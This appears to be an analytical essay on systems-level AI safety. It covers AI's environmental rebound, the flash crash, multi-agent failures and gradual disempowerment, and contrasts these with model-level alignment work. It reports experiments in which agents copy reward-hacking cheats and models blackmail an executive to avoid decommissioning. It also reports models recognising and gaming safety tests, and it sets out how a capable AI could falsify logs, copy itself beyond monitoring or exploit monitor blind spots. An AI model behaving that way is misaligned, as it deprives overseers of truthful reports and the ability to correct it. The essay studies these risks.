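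The 8% figure is one result from a wide range. When Onat and colleagues varied their assumptions in 10,000 simulations, the ordinary car averaged about 28.7 tonnes and the autonomous one 36.8, or 28% more. But autonomous cars from French and American manufacturers had lower figures than their ordinary counterparts. The estimate of extra travel came from 330 people in Qatar who predicted how much they would use an autonomous car, though few of them could have tried one.

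Counting still more kinds of cost can make automated vehicles look beneficial again. In *Automated vehicles and sustainability when considering rebound effects*, Letmathe and Paegert (2025) added social costs and the cost of passengers' time to the environmental costs. They found that traffic in Germany could grow by 34% to 47% before automated vehicles left people worse off than today. Growth of that size would more than cancel a 20% improvement in fuel economy. Someone who counts all these costs may therefore approve of a change that someone who counts only emissions would reject.

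All of these results are forecasts from surveys and models. For AI in farming, researchers could measure the rebound directly by recording the water or fertiliser used per hectare, the number of hectares farmed, and the condition of the river downstream. A company's figures for savings per hectare cover only the first of these.

### Electricity and water for the AI itself

Schön and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that data centres' demand for power could grow from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 gigawatts in 2030. AI could then account for around 70% of data centre capacity. Google reported that its emissions in 2024 were 51% higher than in 2019, even though it had become more efficient and bought more renewable energy.

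Data centres use water for cooling, and so do many of the power stations that supply them. The Stockholm Resilience Centre warns that some of this demand falls on places already short of water. An irrigation program could save water on a farm while the computers that run it draw on a river somewhere else. Discarded equipment can also release lead, mercury and cadmium into soil and water.

### What AI adds to forecasting and science

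An assessment that draws a wide boundary around the system has to include AI's benefits as well as its risks. Galaz and colleagues argue in a 2025 report that AI can help researchers gather data, predict change and support decisions. Victor Galaz has also criticized AI, as lead author of the 2021 article on systemic risks. Google DeepMind funded some of the work on the 2025 report, and two of the contributors work for the company.

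AI is strongest where data is plentiful and predictions can soon be checked against results. Weather is the clearest example. Once trained, a large weather model can produce forecasts with competitive accuracy using far less computing than a conventional simulation. Other models have performed well or very well at estimating how crops would respond if a country suddenly lost its fertiliser supply, though the results varied with the crop and the climate. The VIEWS system forecasts political violence up to three years ahead.

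AI can also extract data that nobody had time to collect by hand. One team used it to find reports of drought effects in German newspapers from 2000 to 2021. Another used it to gather information on more than 22,000 disasters since 1900 from Wikipedia. The Wikipedia dataset was no better than existing ones, partly because newspapers and Wikipedia editors cover some disasters more than others, but it gave researchers something to compare them with. For the 2025 report, a language model sorted papers by the AI methods they used, and its categories agreed with a human check for 88 of 100 sampled papers.

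The same report also describes the limits of these models. They often predict average conditions well and extremes badly, because their training does not specifically penalise them for missing rare events. If floods came in one week out of a hundred, a model that never predicted a flood would be right 99% of the time but would give people living by the river no warning. Training data also come mostly from rich regions with many weather stations. Most models of natural hazards deal with one hazard at a time, although a drought and a conflict may strike the same country together.

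There is less evidence that better forecasts have led to better outcomes. According to the report's chapter on shocks, AI is rarely used openly for decisions about several crises at once, when information is unreliable and the choices are morally difficult. To show that an early warning helped, researchers would have to show that people received it, acted on it and lost less than they would have without it.

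The job given to the AI matters as well. A program that counts fish gives a fishery's managers better feedback. They can check its count against the catch and ignore the count if it looks wrong. A program that sets the quota is itself a controller, so its errors affect the fish directly.

### Does narrow optimisation make things worse?

Pérez-Ortiz (2026) generalises these worries in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. The paper is about *wicked* problems, such as conservation, in which people disagree about the goal, every intervention changes the system, and nobody can be sure what success would look like. She claims that optimising AI for efficiency or another narrow goal, without regard to feedback and long-term effects, is more likely to worsen instability in these problems than to reduce it.

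She accepts optimisation where the goal is clear and the output is easy to measure, such as turning the turbines in a wind farm to produce the most electricity. For wicked problems she proposes *planet-centred AI*. Designers would first map the system around their tool and write down how its output should lead to a better result. They would compare the tool with simpler methods and with no AI, look for rebound effects, and decide in advance what would make them withdraw it.

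Much of this is sensible whether or not her claim is true. The invented farm went bankrupt because its program had too narrow a goal, and a simple map of the system would have included the drought. Pérez-Ortiz also cites a review of 25 generative AI projects in low- and middle-income countries. The people running those projects found that solving one problem often revealed others. This supports mapping the system first, but it does not show that projects without a map did harm.

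Her evidence for the claim itself is mixed. An audit of Twitter, now X, found that ranking posts by engagement promoted hostile political content that users did not prefer. The audit measured harm from a narrow goal, but not in an ecosystem. She also relies on the forecasts about autonomous cars, which show that a rebound could cancel a saving. But higher emissions are not the same as instability, and some of the forecasts predict lower emissions. Her opening example, in which warming seas lead to jellyfish blooms that shut down power stations, does not involve AI, and the link between warming and the blooms is poorly established.

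Pérez-Ortiz calls the claim falsifiable. Her approach would gain support if planet-centred systems reduced rebound effects or left an ecosystem further from its limits, and lose support if they did not. But this test compares two ways of designing AI, while her claim is about whether ordinary AI does more harm than good. Planet-centred systems could do better than ordinary ones even if both made ecosystems more stable, and they could do no better even if ordinary ones did great harm. Testing the claim therefore also requires a comparison with places that don't use AI.

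Researchers would also have to decide beforehand which problems count as wicked. Otherwise a supporter could respond to every success by saying the problem must have been simple. Perrow's theory of accidents had the same weakness.

Researchers could use irrigation to run a fair trial of AI management. Suppose thirty similar farming districts, each on its own river, agreed to take part. Researchers would choose ten at random to use an AI scheduler that maximises yield, ten to use one that also has to protect the river, and ten to carry on as before. Over several years, including at least one drought, they would record the area irrigated, the lowest flow in each river, how quickly its fish recovered, and how many farms failed.

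If rivers and farms in the districts with the yield-maximising scheduler did at least as well in the drought as those in the districts without AI, that would be evidence against Pérez-Ortiz's claim. Several such results, from fisheries and forests as well as farms, would refute it as a general rule. If the districts with the yield-maximising scheduler did worse, that would support the claim, and the districts with the river-protecting scheduler would show whether changing the goal was enough to prevent the harm.

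## Can many AI systems that each seem safe cause a catastrophe together?

On 6 May 2010 the American stock market crashed with no news to explain it. The Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*). Computer programs did much of the trading, and the main ones seem to have followed their instructions. These programs were far simpler than today's AI models, but the crash is one of the best-documented cases of automated systems causing harm together.

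### The flash crash

Traders were already nervous about economic news from Europe. At 2.32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to the official report, quoted by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues in *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market*, the company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the market's volume over the previous minute, whatever the price.

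This rule created a feedback loop. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding much for long. Over the four days that Kirilenko and colleagues studied, such intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts. They therefore had to resell most of what they bought, often to one another. Each resale added to the volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep the contracts. If volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 20,000, the fund's program would raise its sales from 900 to 1,800, even while prices were falling.

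Other traders bought the cheap contracts and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. By 2.45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* reports that firms began to see the low prices as a chance to buy. Prices steadied, but some shares kept falling for several minutes. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2.40 p.m.

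Researchers still disagree about the cause of the crash. The regulators concluded that the large sale triggered it, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. But Chilton (2010), a commissioner at one of the two regulators, wrote in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders traded in the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before. This is evidence against a malfunction or a panic among them, but a trading rule that is harmless on a calm day can still do damage during a huge sale.

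In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the Flash Crash by "spoofing", or misleading other traders with orders he meant to cancel (Peterson, 2015, *More on "Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?"*). Aldrich accepted that Sarao had spoofed the market, but he and his co-authors argued that the crash could have happened without him (UC Santa Cruz, 2016). They pointed to trade reports that arrived up to 90 seconds late. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen explain the crash differently, as a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices in different markets together.

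The crash may have needed several of these conditions at once, as the blocked ferry did. With only one event to study, nobody can remove each condition in turn and see whether prices still fall.

### Three ways for a group of agents to fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the failures of groups of AI agents by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

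*Miscoordination* occurs when agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions. In one experiment, a driving model trained on American rules, under which cars move right for an ambulance, was paired with one trained on Indian rules, under which they move left. Each model was correct by its own rules, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

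In *conflict*, agents have different goals and reach a result that could have been better for some without being worse for anyone. In a 2024 test that Hammond and colleagues describe, 15 language models managed shared resources such as a fishing lake. Even the best models avoided exhausting the resource in only 54% of runs. When one agent took too much, others often took more too. In a separate simulation, five models controlling imaginary countries all escalated disputes in some way, even from a neutral start. Newer models may show more restraint, but greater ability does not remove the incentive to take more than one's share.

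*Collusion* is cooperation between agents that ought to compete. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Profit margins then rose by 28% in areas with two competing stations, and by 9% across all areas with more than one. Researchers measured these margins and inferred that the programs had learned to collude. A program can learn from experience that a price cut gains customers only until the rival matches it, so both programs keep prices high without any agreement between the owners.

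Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that make such failures more likely:

| Risk factor | One way it causes harm |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | A seller's agent knows that a used car is sound but cannot prove it, so the buyer's agent refuses a fair price |
| Network effects | Agents build on one another's small errors until the result is badly wrong |
| Selection pressures | Users keep the agents that win, including any that win by being aggressive |
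| Destabilising dynamics | In 2011 two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until they were asking $24 million for a biology textbook |
| Commitment and trust | Two agents miss a deal that would help both, because neither can make a believable promise |
| Emergent agency | Several models that are safe alone can together do something harmful that none could do by itself |
| Multi-agent security | A malicious message passes from one agent to the next |

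The flash crash is classed under two of the seven factors, network effects and destabilising dynamics. None of the seven is unique to AI, since people and companies also hide information and react to one another. But AI agents can react faster, and there can be more of them because programs are easy to copy. Copies also tend to make the same errors.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested directly whether agents that behave well alone still do so in a group. He ran 17 experiments on six commercial models and registered his plans in advance. He counted 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. More than 16,000 of them used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

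Each agent had to write a program and check it against a set of tests. One test was faulty, so every correct program failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected, which the instructions forbade. Such cheating is a form of *reward hacking*, which means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

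In teams, agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label that showed whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. That comparison may exaggerate the effect, since the teams with no cheats may have had less tempting problems. Vaid therefore also planted records himself and changed one thing at a time. These are results for gpt-5.6-luna from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little:

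| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a sentence saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| One accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, and a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had checked, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

Much of the rise came from the sentence about acceptance, before any teammate had cheated. In the experiment with one accepted cheat, 44% of agents cheated even when the record contained no cheats. For gpt-4.1, an older model, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86%.

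Whether the cheat was labeled accepted or rejected affected how many agents copied it, which suggests that they treated acceptance as permission. The cheat also showed them a method that worked, which may be why many copied it even after a rejection. Vaughan described something similar at NASA, where each accepted flight with damaged O-rings made the next one easier to approve.

To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the earlier code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others were planted to be always honest. The share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Part of that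 gap could again come from differences between problems.

A warning was much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In small teams, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

### What tests of a single agent miss

A developer who tested gpt-5.6-luna alone on these problems would report that it cheated 7% of the time, but the same model would cheat almost every time in a team with one accepted cheat. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) states more generally that tests of single agents cannot predict collusion or cascading failures.

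However, developers can find this problem without running 256 agents. In many of the experiments, one agent read a file that Vaid had planted, and any developer can add such a file to an ordinary test. Behaviour that develops over several rounds, as in the networks or the petrol market, is harder to detect this way because nobody knows in advance what to plant.

The experiments don't show how often this happens in companies. Every task was a programming problem that an honest agent could not fully pass, and in most experiments Vaid supplied the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another team found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so how the models rank may depend on the task.

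The cheating also persisted more in some settings than in others. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on a second problem. A faked test result is also unlikely to cause a catastrophe unless the code controls something dangerous and nobody else checks it.

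### Gradual disempowerment

The flash crash lasted minutes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a much slower danger, in which people lose influence over society although each AI system does what its owner asks. No single powerful model has to escape control. Their argument has six steps:

1. The economy, culture and governments mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
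2. People keep these systems on their side in two ways. They vote and choose what to buy, and the systems also need their work. An army needs soldiers, for example, and soldiers can refuse an order.
3. If AI does the work, both kinds of influence weaken. Workers who lose their wages have less to spend, and a government that taxes AI companies depends less on its citizens.
4. Some existing incentives already harm people. AI can pursue them more effectively.
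5. Trouble in one system spreads to others, as when companies use their profits to influence laws.
6. If all the systems drift in this way, people could permanently lose the power to command resources or change course, and perhaps the means to survive.

Kulveit and colleagues support the early steps of their argument with data. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the economy. They compare a future government funded by AI with states that depend on oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens. The comparison is useful but not conclusive, because Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive a change in who funds them.

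People could lose influence while becoming richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 and people receive all of it. If output grew to 1,000 and people received 200, they would be twice as rich but would direct only a fifth of the spending. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The disempowerment would become absolute if people could no longer afford necessities because AI companies had outbid them for land and energy.

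### Accumulating damage and the polycrisis

Most accounts of AI catastrophe involve one sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the *decisive* hypothesis. In her alternative, the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller harms weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes permanent collapse. Holling gave a similar explanation for the collapse of Lake Michigan's trout population, which decades of fishing had weakened before the lamprey spread.

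Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040, after AI has filled public debate with fakes, eliminated many jobs and made surveillance routine. A cyberattack cuts the power on three continents, markets crash, and governments that people no longer trust cannot organise a response. Riots and wars follow. In gradual disempowerment, by contrast, institutions could keep running smoothly after people had lost control of them.

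A catastrophe involving many AI systems could start with something other than AI. Researchers use *polycrisis* to mean several crises in different systems that interact and do more harm together than they would separately. Michael Lawrence, Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues distinguish slow stresses, such as a warming climate or growing inequality, from the sudden events that trigger a crisis. One stress can cause several crises, and one crisis can start or worsen another.

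Kasirzadeh also expects collapse to be most likely when outside events further strain a weakened society. A heatwave like the one that reduced French nuclear output in 2026 is a plausible example. In a hypothetical scenario, farms with similar irrigation programs might all pump more water at once during the heatwave, and people who had learned to distrust official messages might ignore a request to save electricity.

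Shared stress makes crises much more likely to coincide. Suppose a power shortage, a crop failure and serious unrest each happen in one year out of ten. If they were independent, all three would occur together once in 1,000 years. Now suppose that one year in ten brings a severe drought, and that each crisis has a 50% chance of happening in a drought year but is rarer in other years, so it still happens in one year out of ten on average. All three would then coincide about once in 80 years. A government that planned for each crisis separately would miss this change, because none of them would have become more common.

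### Objections and replies

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that both Kulveit's team and Kasirzadeh describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. In their scenarios, he writes, feedback only makes things worse, whereas real societies resist through strikes, new laws and political movements. People may also react to what they expect AI to do before it happens, just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank.

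He somewhat overstates the case against Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of accumulating damage includes partial recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues also anticipated part of the objection. They accept that people can still intervene, but argue that companies or countries that hold back will lose ground to those that don't. A remedy in one system can also weaken another. For example, if governments replaced lost wages with payments, citizens would depend more on the state while the state depended less on them.

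This reply shows why resistance would be difficult, but neither it nor Jedlička establishes whether resistance would succeed. Jedlička expects that social conflict could also make events more abrupt. The outcome probably depends on whether people organise while employers and governments still need them.

A second objection is that competition also rewards companies for serving people, since companies that ignore their customers lose them to rivals. Kulveit and colleagues agree that markets work this way now, but say this is because customers have money, which most of them earn by working. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, since they no longer work but businesses and politicians still court them for their savings and votes. The dispute is therefore about whether people would keep their property and political rights once their work was no longer needed. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that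 ownership would be enough, and cite the English landowners who lost power to industrialists during the industrial revolution.

It is also unclear why the loss would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the spread of Covid-19 showed. But the pandemic shows how quickly harm can spread and is little evidence about whether recovery is possible. She also responds to the complaint that her hypothesis is too complex to predict anything, arguing that complexity is a reason to monitor society for warning signs and build simulations. This is sensible, but early warning signals have performed poorly even in lakes.

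*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets out one path in more detail, in which AI becomes capable, companies adopt it widely, and people lose their jobs and can no longer afford to live. Its diagram makes the steps easier to criticise, but does not establish how likely each one is or why governments would fail to intervene. Kulveit and colleagues call the thresholds beyond which people could not regain influence an open research question.

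### What researchers have measured

The evidence becomes much weaker as the claims become larger:

| Claim | Evidence so far | A further test |
|---|---|---|
| Trading programs can crash a market by reacting to one another | Measured, though researchers dispute the cause | Replay the day in a simulated market and remove one condition at a time |
| One accepted cheat leads other agents to cheat | Measured in controlled experiments on programming | Examine the records of agents at work in companies |
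| AI agents exhaust shared resources or escalate conflicts | Simulated with older models | Repeat the simulations with current models |
| Governments and markets serve people less once they stop needing their work | Argued, partly from oil states | Compare regions where AI replaces workers at different speeds |
| Accumulated damage from AI leads to permanent collapse | Argued, with an invented scenario | Simulate which links would have to fail, and whether repairs could keep up |

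Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the slow route as it develops. Governments could track labour's share of income, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how hard new laws are for people to understand. A fall in labour's share would support only the early part of the argument. Stronger evidence would be governments starting to ignore voters in the places where workers had lost the most income to AI.

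## How does this approach differ from mainstream AI safety, and which objections hold?

Most AI safety researchers start with *model-level safety*, which is work on the behaviour of a single AI model. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes how researchers train the company's model, Claude, to be helpful, harmless and honest, and test whether it stays that way in a wide range of situations.

Mainstream AI safety in late 2026 includes several kinds of work. *Alignment training* teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, by showing it examples or rewarding good answers. *Evaluations* test the result, often in staged situations where the model could gain something by misbehaving. *Interpretability* researchers study the computations inside a model to find out why it acts as it does. Companies also publish *safety frameworks*, which list the dangerous abilities they will test for and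 the precautions they will take if they find them.

Most of this work responds to the threat of a capable model pursuing aims its makers did not intend. Developers cannot write an aim into a model directly. They can only reward behaviour, and models with different aims may behave identically during training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) produced a mild version of this problem by training models on documents describing different intended values, then giving them identical alignment training. They found that the models could still end up with different values.

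A model with an unintended aim may also have a reason to resist correction, because it cannot pursue the aim after a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a staged test in which a model reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is about to decommission it and that he is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests like this.

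In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models fairly well aligned but is very worried about future ones. So the mainstream case for model-level work rests more on the harm that more capable models might do than on the harm that models do today.

| | Model-level safety | Systems approach |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | A model, sometimes with its filters and monitors | People, organisations, machines and ecosystems, including any model among them |
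| Kind of harm | Dangerous answers and actions, up to loss of control over AI | Any loss that the people concerned name, including losses in which every part works as intended |
| Evidence accepted | Rates of misbehaviour in tests, training experiments, readings of a model's internals | Accident investigations, hazard analyses, studies of daily work |
| Place of intervention | Training, filters, monitoring, decisions about release | Any of these, and also management, law, working procedures and the choice not to use AI |

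The two columns overlap in practice. Anthropic's team also works on "the safety structures we build around" its models, and a safety framework constrains a company rather than a model.

### Is reliability mistaken for safety?

Roel Dobbe applied system safety to AI in 2022. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), he objects to how the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts, defines systems and safety. The report defines a system as one or more models plus components such as a user interface or content filter, without including people, and defines safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe argues that anyone who draws the system's boundary this way will look for remedies inside that boundary and overlook others, such as training the users or banning a use.

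His central complaint is that the field treats a model's reliability as if it were safety. A facial recognition system can help a government persecute a minority, and greater accuracy makes it more effective at this. Conversely, the weather models used in aviation are sometimes wrong. Their errors can be costly but rarely endanger anyone, because pilots get fresh measurements and are trained for sudden changes in weather.

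The distinction is sound, as the Mars Polar Lander and railway signal examples show. But "reliability" is a poor description of some model-level work. Much alignment research examines whether the specification captures what people want, and whether a model that appears to meet it would still do so when nobody was checking. The weather example is also limited, because a model with aims of its own, unlike a bad forecast, might adapt to get past the pilot.

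Dobbe acknowledges that the international report discussed systemic risks, including disruption to jobs, market concentration, single points of failure, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. The report also recommended system safety approaches, though not in its summary. Mainstream researchers have therefore not ignored these risks. Dobbe's criticism of the report's remedies still holds, because the report focused on technical ones, and retraining a model cannot fix market concentration.

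### Is "safe general-purpose AI" a contradiction?

Dobbe goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. He has two arguments for this.

Safety requirements come from the setting in which people use a technology. Engineers work out what the whole system must never do, then derive from that what each part must never do. A general-purpose model has no particular setting, so its developer has nothing to derive the requirements from.

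This shows that no developer can certify a model as safe for every use. A general-purpose technology can still be made acceptably safe, as mains electricity was with fuses, wiring rules and qualified electricians. For some hazards, the developer also knows enough about the setting to judge what is safe. A company that offers a chatbot to the public can assume that someone will ask it for help with a biological weapon. There is no other safeguard between the answer and that user, so analysing the whole system still leads to a constraint on the model.

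Dobbe's second argument is better. Leveson uses the term *curse of flexibility* for what happens when designers face no physical limits. Adding functions to a program takes only more code, so designers keep adding them until nobody understands what the program should and should not do. When something goes wrong, they add a patch because that is quicker than reconsidering the design. Dobbe sees large generative models as the extreme case, since even their developers cannot fully explain how they work. Other companies then build products on these models, so the people who made the software are even further removed from those who know the hospital or power station where it is used.

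The curse also makes hazard analysis harder, because STPA requires a list of the commands each controller can give. An irrigation scheduler can start a pump, stop it or change its rate, and an analyst can check all three. But an analyst can't list every command available to a coding agent that can run any program.

Dobbe advises preferring simpler models, or no AI at all, for safety-critical work. That is reasonable for irrigation, which does not need a model that can also write software. The advice helps less when the work is general. A company that wants an agent to find and fix faults in unfamiliar code cannot replace that agent with a system that has only three commands.

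### Old failures in new companies

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that no score, however high, makes a harmful system safe. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model separates one kind of case from another. The paper borrows its title and argument from Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which attacked American carmakers for blaming crashes on drivers and roads.

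They list six lessons from past disasters that they think the AI industry has not learned:

| Lesson | One earlier case | What they see in AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Challenger | Developers treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives outweigh caution | Boeing 737 MAX | Targets reward releases and growth, and safety reviewers have no veto |
| Permanent rush uses up safety margins | Chernobyl | Companies talk of an "AI race" and ship products quickly |
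| Nobody wants bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Findings about harm go through lawyers and publicists |
| Safe parts do not make a safe system | Chernobyl | Filters and certified models take the place of oversight of the whole |
| Designers push responsibility onto operators | Uber's self-driving car | A "human in the loop" takes the blame |

About two and a half years before the bank collapsed, its risk department ran a stress test. The test showed that a rise in interest rates would lower the value of the bank's bonds. In response, the department changed assumptions in the risk model. Rates rose, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. An AI company could make the same mistake by rewriting an evaluation after a model failed it.

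In 2018, an Uber test car failed to recognise a person with a bicycle and killed them. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The driver's job was to watch a machine that usually needed no help, a task Bainbridge found people do badly. Kroll and colleagues use Madeleine Elish's term for someone in this position, a *moral crumple zone*. Like the front of a car, the person absorbs the damage and protects the rest of the system.

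These parallels are plausible, but the right-hand column is mostly an interpretation of the industry, and Kroll and colleagues did not measure how common these practices are. They also chose their cases from disasters, so the cases cannot show how dangerous the habits are. Chernobyl, which illustrates three of the six lessons, is a disputed example. Kroll and colleagues cite the operators' insistence that they followed procedure, while Perrow thought the accident involved large, avoidable mistakes.

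Researchers could test part of the claim directly by counting how often a safety team at an AI company asked for a delay and how often it got one, and by checking whether staff who raised problems later lost influence.

Kroll and colleagues also give an example of software companies doing better. Engineers who keep large websites running agree on an *error budget*. A target of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month, and once a service has used up those minutes, its engineers can hold back new features. Managers can overrule them, but doing so has consequences, including a written review. The method works because managers commit to it before they are under pressure to launch, and because an unreliable website loses customers. A company may have no such incentive to prevent harm to people who never use its product, and Kroll and colleagues expect that regulation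 will have to provide one in those cases.

Proponents of this approach call good results on alignment and robustness tests necessary but insufficient to establish safety. Their dispute with mainstream AI safety is therefore partly about how much model-level work achieves.

### How far does alignment training carry over?

Kutasov and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that model-level work has measurable effects. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three staged tests in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

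| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of similar situations in which an AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar situations in which the AI also explains its values | 3% |
| The same, with about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people who face an ethical dilemma | About 1% |

The last row is the most informative. In the advice data, the person has the dilemma and the AI only discusses it, so the training looks quite unlike the test. Training on this data still worked as well as 28 times as much training on cases that resembled the test. It also improved the model's score on a separate, broader audit, whereas training on the test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits.

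If a developer trains a model on cases like those in a test, the model's score improves, but the test becomes a worse guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues say that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, had a blackmail rate near zero. It still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, in situations far from its training.

Interpretability researchers found a related problem in the same model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by a Google DeepMind team, reports that Sonnet 4.5's measured misalignment fell to 0% on Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass them. When researchers at Anthropic partly suppressed this recognition inside the model, the rate rose to about 8%. Without access to the model's internals, the company might have accepted the 0% result.

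More recent results are also mixed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods against ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, on longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. But the team chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, and a model that hides its aims well is dangerous partly because no benchmark measures such hiding yet.

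Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also lists four case studies from July 2026 in which leading models from several developers misbehaved by sabotaging code, helping with fraud, coaching whistleblowers and falsifying labels meant for monitoring AI. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

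Lindsey and Kutasov, who both work at Anthropic, reach compatible conclusions. Some training carries over to situations that look quite different, but developers cannot yet predict how far. Even the AI's name can matter, since Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the sabotage tests when the scenario called the AI something other than Claude. Kutasov's team adds that its experiments used mainly small and medium-sized models from one company, and that its methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if training rewarded cheating.

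So describing model-level work as a minor improvement to one component understates its value. If a cut from 22% to 1% in staged tests carries over to real use, it reduces a cause of harm in every system that uses the model. But no published rate is low or certain enough for the people around the model to stop monitoring it.

### When the controller cannot control

The most serious objection to the systems approach is that a control structure needs controllers who understand what they control and can restrain it. An engineer can do both with a valve, but a very capable AI might try to mislead the engineer and might rewrite the company's safety rules.

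Such a model could attack every part of the control loop. It could falsify logs, which would cut off its controllers' feedback, or copy itself to an unmonitored computer, where it would escape both their feedback and their commands. It could also act on the levels above its operators, for example by helping to lobby against a law, or by doing so much of a company's research that few employees remained who could notice and report a problem. Each success would make the next one easier, so control could fail gradually.

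Feedback is already getting worse in one respect. Developers get feedback partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

A model's aims matter even to someone who works only on the system. Suppose a company's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day and attempt a forbidden action in one task out of 1,000. If a monitor stops 90% of those ten attempts, one gets through each day. Halving the attempts through training would then help as much as halving the share the monitor misses. But the 90% rate holds only if the attempts aren't concentrated in the monitor's blind spots. If a model made all ten attempts there, all ten would get through. Leading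 monitors do have blind spots, and Anthropic's researchers have built a benchmark from transcripts that exploit them.

Systems analysis can still find hazards despite this objection. Analysts using STPA already consider whether somebody, including an AI, could cause each scenario on purpose. Barrett's team listed many of these routes when it applied the method to loss of control. The objection is stronger against the remedies. An analyst can require an agent to stop within a second of an order, but that constraint protects nobody if the agent can evade the order.

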